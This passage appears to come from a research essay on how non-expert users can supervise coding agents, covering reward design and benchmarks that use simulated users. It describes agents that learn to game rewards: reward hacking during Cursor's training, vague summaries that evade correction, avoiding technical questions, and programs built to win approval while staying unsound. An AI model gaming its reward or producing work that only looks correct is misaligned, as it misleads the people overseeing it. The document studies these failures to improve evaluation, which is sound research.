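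The third stage would also need changing for non-experts. It penalises any question the user can't answer, so an agent might learn to avoid simultaneous bookings instead of explaining them. A better rule would penalise a "DontKnow" answer only if the agent then gives up. An agent that follows up by asking about two guests wanting the same table, and gets a usable answer, should earn the full reward.

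### Which reactions are safer to train on

The safest reactions to train on are about things the user decides. If the agent writes "Guests get their deposit back up to 24 hours before the booking" and the owner changes it to 48, her correction is reliable however little she knows about software. A polished explanation is unlikely to persuade her that her own rule is different. Training on corrections could still teach an agent to write summaries too vague to correct, so the reward should also count how many specific rules the user has confirmed.

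| Reaction | What a non-expert can judge | What training might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting or confirming a stated rule | Whether it is her rule | Vague summaries |
| "DontCare" | Whether the subject interests her | Safe questions, and silence about hidden risks |
| "DontKnow" | Whether she understands the question | Avoidance of technical subjects, if the reward penalises it |
| Keeping the agent's work | Whether it seems to function | Faults that don't show in use |
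| Approving the finished program | Whether she likes it | A convincing program that may be unsound |

Her confirmed rules can also become automatic tests, which don't depend on how the program looks to her. These tests also need protection from reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the job as intended. Cursor saw unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 to rebuild deleted features, with tests deciding the reward. Keeping some tests out of the training would help developers notice this.

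"DontCare" is still useful for reducing trivial questions, but it should have a small weight and shouldn't count against questions about payments, private data or anything else where a mistake would do serious harm. Complaints are more informative than praise. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and if a guest complains that someone else is sitting at the table they paid for, that is excellent evidence of a fault. But such evidence arrives late, and a restaurant that has never had a double booking may just have been lucky.

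Approval of the finished program is the least safe reward, because training can make a program look better without making it work better. Developers can still use approval in moderation. *CharacterFlywheel* didn't train directly on thumbs-up predictions, but used them as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers. One version had already gone wrong. Its reward model, trained on people's preferences, scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, but a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. *CharacterFlywheel* now treats anything above 65% as a warning. A coding agent would need a similar warning system, with engineers regularly inspecting a sample of finished programs for faults that their owners can't see.

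## Whether tests with simulated users measure real supervision

Most of the scores for these methods of questioning and training come from tests in which a language model plays the user. These include the tests with Zhou and colleagues' 37 websites, the freelance jobs in SWE-Clar and the planted gaps in HiL-Bench. If simulated users don't behave like the restaurant owner, a method could do well in every test and still leave her unable to supervise her site.

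### What a sound test needs

A sandwiching experiment on coding agents has to get four things right before its result says much about the owner.

- Somebody must know what she wants before the agent asks its first question. Otherwise the agent's suggestions can shape the answer key.
- The user must be ignorant in the way real users are, which includes misunderstanding a question and answering it confidently.
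- The judge must be able to see what she can't, for example by making two bookings at the same instant or opening the guest list without logging in.
- An expert must supervise the same agent on the same task, to show how much better informed supervision would have been.

### An answer key for a user who never existed

In Zhou and colleagues' test, the simulated user's intent is known exactly because language models wrote it. The researchers collected the interface elements of working websites, had a model with web search gather public information about each site, and had a model turn all this into a requirements document without low-level technical detail. The document therefore describes a finished site rather than what someone wanted before it was built.

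This can produce an odd simulated user. In the case about website templates, the user must not understand technical terms, yet the hidden document asks for filters by page builder and names Elementor and Gutenberg. Both are tools for laying out pages in WordPress, a publishing system that the request never mentions. A real person making that request might be happy with a directory unrelated to WordPress, but the missing filters would count as failures in the score.

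The score also counts requirements that the user did nothing to bring about. One of the hired participant's ten cases was a university website. The published questions are about the site's goals, what makes a university look trustworthy and how to organise the content. The resulting document earned full marks for multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Another topic in the interview may have covered logins, but a model could also have added this feature because universities usually have it, and the mark would be the same. Part of an alignment score may therefore not reflect supervision.

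A document is also easier to get right than a program. A document can get credit for including a rule that only staff may see the guest list, before there is any server that could leak it. Zhou and colleagues also had people score finished websites, and these human raters, like the AI judge, gave higher scores to the sites from the tree method. The human raters gave the baseline sites 0.453 and the AI judge gave them 0.338, but the human raters scored only sites that could be put online successfully, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully study supervision of the code itself.

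### Judges that agree with one another

To validate the AI judge, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen3 model grade the same 80 cases. Agreement between each pair of models ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The result therefore doesn't depend much on which of the three does the grading, but an expert might still grade differently, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. For example, all three might accept "the site keeps customer data secure" as covering a rule about who can open the guest list, while an engineer would ask how the site keeps the data secure.

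High agreement can also be partly luck. Suppose two judges each give full marks to 80% of requirements, choosing at random. They will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the 0.87 is plain percentage agreement and chance agreement is 0.68, kappa is (0.87 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.59, which is respectable but much less impressive than 0.87.

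People checked the list of requirements and called only 0.5% of them unreasonable. So the list given to the judge was sensible, but we still don't know whether the judge recognised the requirements reliably.

One way to check an AI judge is to have it grade work that people have already accepted. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from recorded coding sessions and had their judge grade the code changes from those sessions. Only 73 of 93 passed. About 35% of the goals these changes missed were about the process, such as finding the cause of a fault before editing anything, which finished code can't show. Some of the changes were incomplete, and a few were wrong. A similar check on Zhou and colleagues' judge would take little work. A business analyst could write a document from the full hidden intent, and if it scored 0.8, the 0.670 that the tree method reached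 with GPT-5 would look much better.

*UserSWE* gives less support for leaving verdicts to a single model. Its framework runs tests after every turn, has one model write a verdict and the user's next message, and has a model from another company review both before they count. The reviewer rewrote 40.9% of these decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of those it reviewed and Claude Opus 5 only 25.4%, so reviewers differed widely in strictness. A reviewer can find more to object to in a verdict and a message than in a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, but 87.4% of the objections might have changed the score, the next message or whether the task counted as finished.

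### Playing a user who doesn't know

Zhou and colleagues' simulated user runs on DeepSeek R1 because they found it the best at playing the role. GPT-5 and Claude would not answer "DontCare" or "DontKnow" as a non-expert would. Models that can explain technical details such as database locks apparently have trouble acting as if they can't. Newer models may do this better, but any test that uses a strong model to simulate a non-expert should first check that the model can play the role.

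To see how closely the simulated user resembles a person, the researchers gave human annotators 272 test questions, each with the hidden document and an unfinished conversation, and asked for the next answer. Agreement among the annotators was 0.722. DeepSeek R1's agreement with the answers the annotators had in common was 0.677, and a smaller model, which played the user in the training experiments, reached 0.707.

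The gap between the simulator and a person is probably wider than the two figures suggest, because they cover different questions. The annotators' 0.722 covers all the questions, including ambiguous ones, whereas the simulator's 0.677 covers only those the annotators agreed on, which were probably easier. If both figures are shares of questions, the annotators agreed on about 196 of the 272, and the simulator gave a different answer on about 63 of those. Another person would probably have matched the agreed answers more often than the simulator did.

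More importantly, the annotators had the document too, so the comparison shows how well a model with the answers imitates people who also have them. The restaurant owner has no such document. She might say 48 hours on Monday and then remember on Thursday that large parties have a different rule. She might also lose patience, which a simulated user never does. If Zhou and colleagues' interview covers the five main branches in the order its prompt lists them, business rules come last. An owner who gives up two-thirds of the way through would then miss some of the questions that only she can answer.

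### The missing expert

In Zhou and colleagues' design, the expert only grades the result, and they treat full agreement with the hidden intent as the upper limit. But an engineer who supervised GPT-5 for an hour wouldn't reach full marks either, because the engineer doesn't know the owner's refund rule without asking. What we would like to know is how much of the distance between unaided and expert supervision a method covers:

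$$G = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{unaided}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{unaided}}}$$

With GPT-5, free dialogue scored 0.503 and the tree scored 0.670. Nobody tested an expert supervising the same model, so the data don't show how much of the gap between free dialogue and expert supervision the tree closed. It would be about 85% (0.167/0.197) if the expert scored 0.70, but about 37% (0.167/0.447) if the expert scored 0.95.

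Other benchmarks have different reference points. SWE-Clar includes runs in which the agent gets every requirement at the start, which show what it can do with complete information. SWE-Together has the recorded solutions, which show what one past session produced. Neither shows what an agent would achieve with an expert supervisor, who would also start with incomplete information but would know which questions to ask and which faults to look for.

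### What recorded users do

A more realistic simulated user has to be based on what real users do. The largest public record of this is SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted it in about another 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Real users therefore steer mostly by objecting to what the agent has done. In Zhou and colleagues' interview, by contrast, the user reacts to questions before the agent has done anything to object to.

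The record covers only developers who opted in, and the logging tool doesn't capture sessions in which they give up and discard everything the agent wrote. Both limits would exclude a restaurant owner who quit in frustration. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding, but these users could often read the code. The most common type among them, according to labels assigned by a language model, was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting details.

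Users can object often and still miss what matters. They objected about equally often whether the agent wrote all the committed code or none of it. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in changes written entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users who relied entirely on the agent evidently didn't make up for the extra weaknesses by objecting more.

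This is a problem for benchmarks that treat few corrections as a sign of a good agent. In SWE-Together, an explicit correction counts as 1 and a gentler nudge as 0.2. Across seven models, this count had a correlation of −0.92 with the pass rate, so stronger models needed less correcting. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, build the count into the score:

$$\text{burden-adjusted success} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

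Here $s$ is the share of goals met, $n_{\text{real}}$ is how many messages the real user sent after the opening request, and $n_{\text{sim}}$ is how many the simulated user sent. An agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs seven messages where the real user sent three scores 0.8 × 4/8, or 0.4. Penalizing extra messages makes sense when the user is a developer who notices mistakes. But the restaurant owner would send no message about an exposed guest list, so the agent that exposed it would lose no points for burdening her. An agent that asked her two good questions about privacy would lose points because her answers count as messages.

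### How the 2026 benchmarks build their users

Researchers can't simply replay a user's recorded messages to a new agent, because each message responds to what the original agent did. "You committed that too early" makes no sense to an agent that hasn't committed anything. In SWE-Together, the simulator has the real user's later messages and a condition for sending each one, and it sends nothing if no condition applies. Kim and colleagues instead have models extract what the user wanted, what would satisfy the user and what led the user to raise each point. The simulator then uses this information to write new messages.

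Other benchmarks add a simulated user to existing programming tasks. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) bases its user on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers. This user reveals requirements a few at a time and searches the agent's files before replying. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) gives the simulated user the full bug report but no access to the code, and has it check each reply for made-up claims, such as having run a program. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) uses three of SWE-chat's user types, including the "Vague Requester", who gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent.

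*UserSWE* bases its simulated users' habits on 20,859 sessions with a company's internal coding assistant. It sets in advance how the user's clarity and guesses about the cause change from turn to turn, so every agent gets the same sequence.

| Study | Size | Who plays the user | Main result | Does the user lack knowledge or withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues (SWE-chat) | Almost 18,000 sessions | Real developers | Pushback after about 46% of prompts, clarification in about 3% of turns | Lacks it, but as developers do |
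| Zhou and colleagues | 37 websites | A model with the full requirements, as a non-technical entrepreneur | 0.670 with the tree and 0.503 with free dialogue, on GPT-5 | Withholds requirements and acts out ignorance of technical terms |
| Wu and colleagues (SWE-Together) | 109 tasks | A model with the recorded user's messages | Claude Opus 4.8 passed most often (63%) and needed the least correcting | Withholds |
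| Raghavendra and colleagues (SWE-Interact) | 75 tasks | A model with the full task, as a terse senior developer | The best models fell from about 50% to about 25% | Withholds, and can inspect the code |
| King and Flanigan (Dialogue-SWEBench) | 500 problems | A model with the full fault report | GPT-5 mini solved 58.8% and GPT-5 58.0% with the same setup | Withholds, and can't see the code |
| *UserSWE* | 72 tasks | A model with a fixed pool of facts and changing habits of speech | The leading agent depends on how many turns are allowed | Partly lacks it, and can be wrong about the cause |
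| Brehme and colleagues (SWE-DIVE) | 11 tasks in a pilot | A model with the task and its solution, in one of three roles | 3 of 11 solved for the Vague Requester, 4 of 11 for each of the others | Withholds |
| Kim and colleagues (SWE-WhatIf) | 89 sessions | A model with an account of the recorded user's aims | The best simulator at telling apart agents that avoid and repeat recorded mistakes | Withholds, within what the real user raised |

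Nearly all the simulated users in the table have the knowledge the agent needs but withhold it, so the agent can get it by asking any reasonable question. Agents earn no credit on such benchmarks for explaining a technical problem well enough for someone like the owner to form an opinion.

The simulated user in *UserSWE* comes closest to lacking knowledge, since it can insist on the wrong cause. But after each turn, it chooses what to say partly from the results of hidden tests, which the owner wouldn't have, so it can point out failures that a real user might not notice. It starts with the most serious failure that a user could observe, then moves on to neglected business rules and rarer cases.

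In the SWE-DIVE pilot, the Vague Requester's first message names a particular function and the file to look in, which only a programmer would call vague. The simulated user's approval of the agent's work was more realistic. In one task, the agent made a small repair, then rewrote much of the file after the user asked whether the repair handled every combination. The user replied, "looks fine to me", although ten tests that had passed before the rewrite now failed. The restaurant owner could easily approve broken code in the same way after asking whether her deposits work in every case. The pilot covered only 11 tasks and one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it can't show how often this happens.

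Task selection also favours users who know what they want. SWE-Together kept only 109 of 11,260 sessions because it needed clear goals and results that could be checked on a local machine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves little room for ambiguous or open-ended work, which is where the owner needs the most help.

### Too helpful, too passive or too demanding

Raghavendra and colleagues cite warnings from earlier studies that simulated users can be too cooperative and too alike in style, and can inflate agents' success. Their own comparison is consistent with this. When they replaced the nitpicker with a neutral user who simply gives the requirements when asked, four of the five agents solved more tasks, and conversations were about half as long for most agents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the nitpicker. The difference is only five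 tasks out of 75, so the pattern across models is more convincing than any one result.

*UserSWE* found that the ideal user is unusual. Only 19% of real sessions that changed code opened with a clear description and a correct idea of the cause, and fewer than 1% kept both for five turns in a row on the same issue. The study also tested four agents on the same 50 tasks with this ideal user and with a realistic one. The score gives full credit for a solution in one turn and less for each extra turn.

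| Agent | Clear and correct user | Realistic user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three of the four agents did better with the ideal user, but by different amounts. An unrealistic user can therefore distort comparisons between agents as well as raise their scores.

Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes made by four designs of simulated user on 89 sessions, with an AI labelling the errors. A plain simulator given only the user's goals asked for something earlier than the real user had in 77.5% of its replays, which gives the agent information it should have had to find out. A simulator modelled on SWE-Interact's often did the same (53.4%), and was the most likely of the four to demand work the real user never requested, such as running the checks again (70.2%). SWE-Together's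 simulator rarely made requests too early, but in 96.1% of its replays it was passive at some point, accepting the work or just telling the agent to continue, because none of its prepared messages fitted.

Four annotators compared 156 pairs of sessions, each with one real session and one from SWE-Together's user simulator, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. A simulated user can therefore seem human to readers and still fail to steer the agent as a person would when the agent does something new.

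Kim and colleagues tested steering more directly. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and another told to avoid them. With a good simulated user, the second agent should get a better burden-adjusted score. It did so in 66.3% of comparisons with their own simulator. With the other three designs, it did so in 50.6% to 55.6% of comparisons, which isn't reliably better than chance, even though the two agents differed in exactly the behaviour that mattered to the user. Even their own simulator failed to favour the second agent in about a third of comparisons, and an AI judged success in all the replays.

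The choice of model to play the user can also affect which agent scores higher. In SWE-Interact, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user. When GPT-5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0%. The margins of error are wide, but a ranking that can reverse when the simulated user changes isn't a safe basis for choosing an agent. About 12% of the causes of failure that Raghavendra and colleagues identified weren't the agent's fault, because they were requirements the simulated user never mentioned.

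We can't tell from these findings whether Zhou and colleagues overestimate or underestimate their gains. Their simulated user can only answer the question it is asked, so it can't reveal the whole document at once. But it answers every question truthfully and in order, which probably helps a method that asks many questions more than one that asks few.

### What people can add

Baumann and colleagues cite a position paper, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for the point that even recent benchmarks neglect how people and agents work together. This gap is widest for non-experts. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, and Kim and colleagues recruited 16 people who already used coding agents. Kim's participants supplied their own sessions and read simulated replays of them with three different agents. Afterward, 14 changed how they ranked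 the agents and 10 changed their first choice, but the study doesn't show that the new rankings were better.

Simulated users are popular partly because they cost much less than real ones. In Dialogue-SWEBench, GPT-5 mini cost about $0.24 per problem, or about $120 for all 500. SWE-Interact costs $11.80 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.8, but 75 attempts still cost less than $900. Testing one method with 75 restaurant owners would cost $24,000 if each owner spent three hours at $40 an hour and an engineer spent two hours on each site at $100 an hour.

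Human participants are also hard to reuse. Once the owner has answered a question about refunds, she has a refund rule in mind, so she will be easier for the next agent to interview. A simulated user starts afresh every time, so researchers can change one question and see what difference it makes. King and Flanigan used simulated users to compare three setups on the same 500 problems. Averaged over four models, an ordinary coding agent solved 32.9% of the problems, an agent prompted to resolve ambiguity solved 44.1%, and an agent that kept a list of what it still didn't know solved 46.9%. An improvement as small as the one between the last two would be very expensive to detect with people.

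But repetition only reduces random error. If a simulated owner never misunderstands a question, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how well a method works for owners who never misunderstand questions. A modest number of human sessions can correct for this. Let $\bar{s}_N$ be the average score over all $N$ tasks with simulated users. On $n$ of those tasks, real people take part as well, and the averages are $\bar{h}_n$ for them and $\bar{s}_n$ for the simulated users. An estimate of the score with real people is then

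$$\hat{h} = \bar{s}_N + (\bar{h}_n - \bar{s}_n).$$

Suppose simulated owners average 0.67 over 200 tasks. Real owners also do 20 of those tasks and average 0.52, while simulated owners average 0.66 on the same 20. Subtracting that difference of 0.14 from 0.67 gives an estimate of 0.53 for real owners on all 200 tasks. This estimate is more precise than one from the 20 human sessions alone if the same tasks are hard for both real and simulated owners. If they aren't, the simulator adds little. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each method, because a simulator may inflate scores more for long interviews than for short ones.

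The human sessions would need owners with real businesses, since handing people a list of requirements gives them the answers again. But using real owners makes it harder to know beforehand what they want. Interviewing an owner before the session would remind her of her rules, and interviewing her afterwards would let the agent's suggestions influence her answers. A year of her refund records would help, because they show what she does when a guest cancels 47 hours ahead. Each owner would use only one method. A separate group of engineers would supervise the same agent for the same businesses, and could ask the owners questions. Other engineers would then attack every finished site without knowing who had supervised it.
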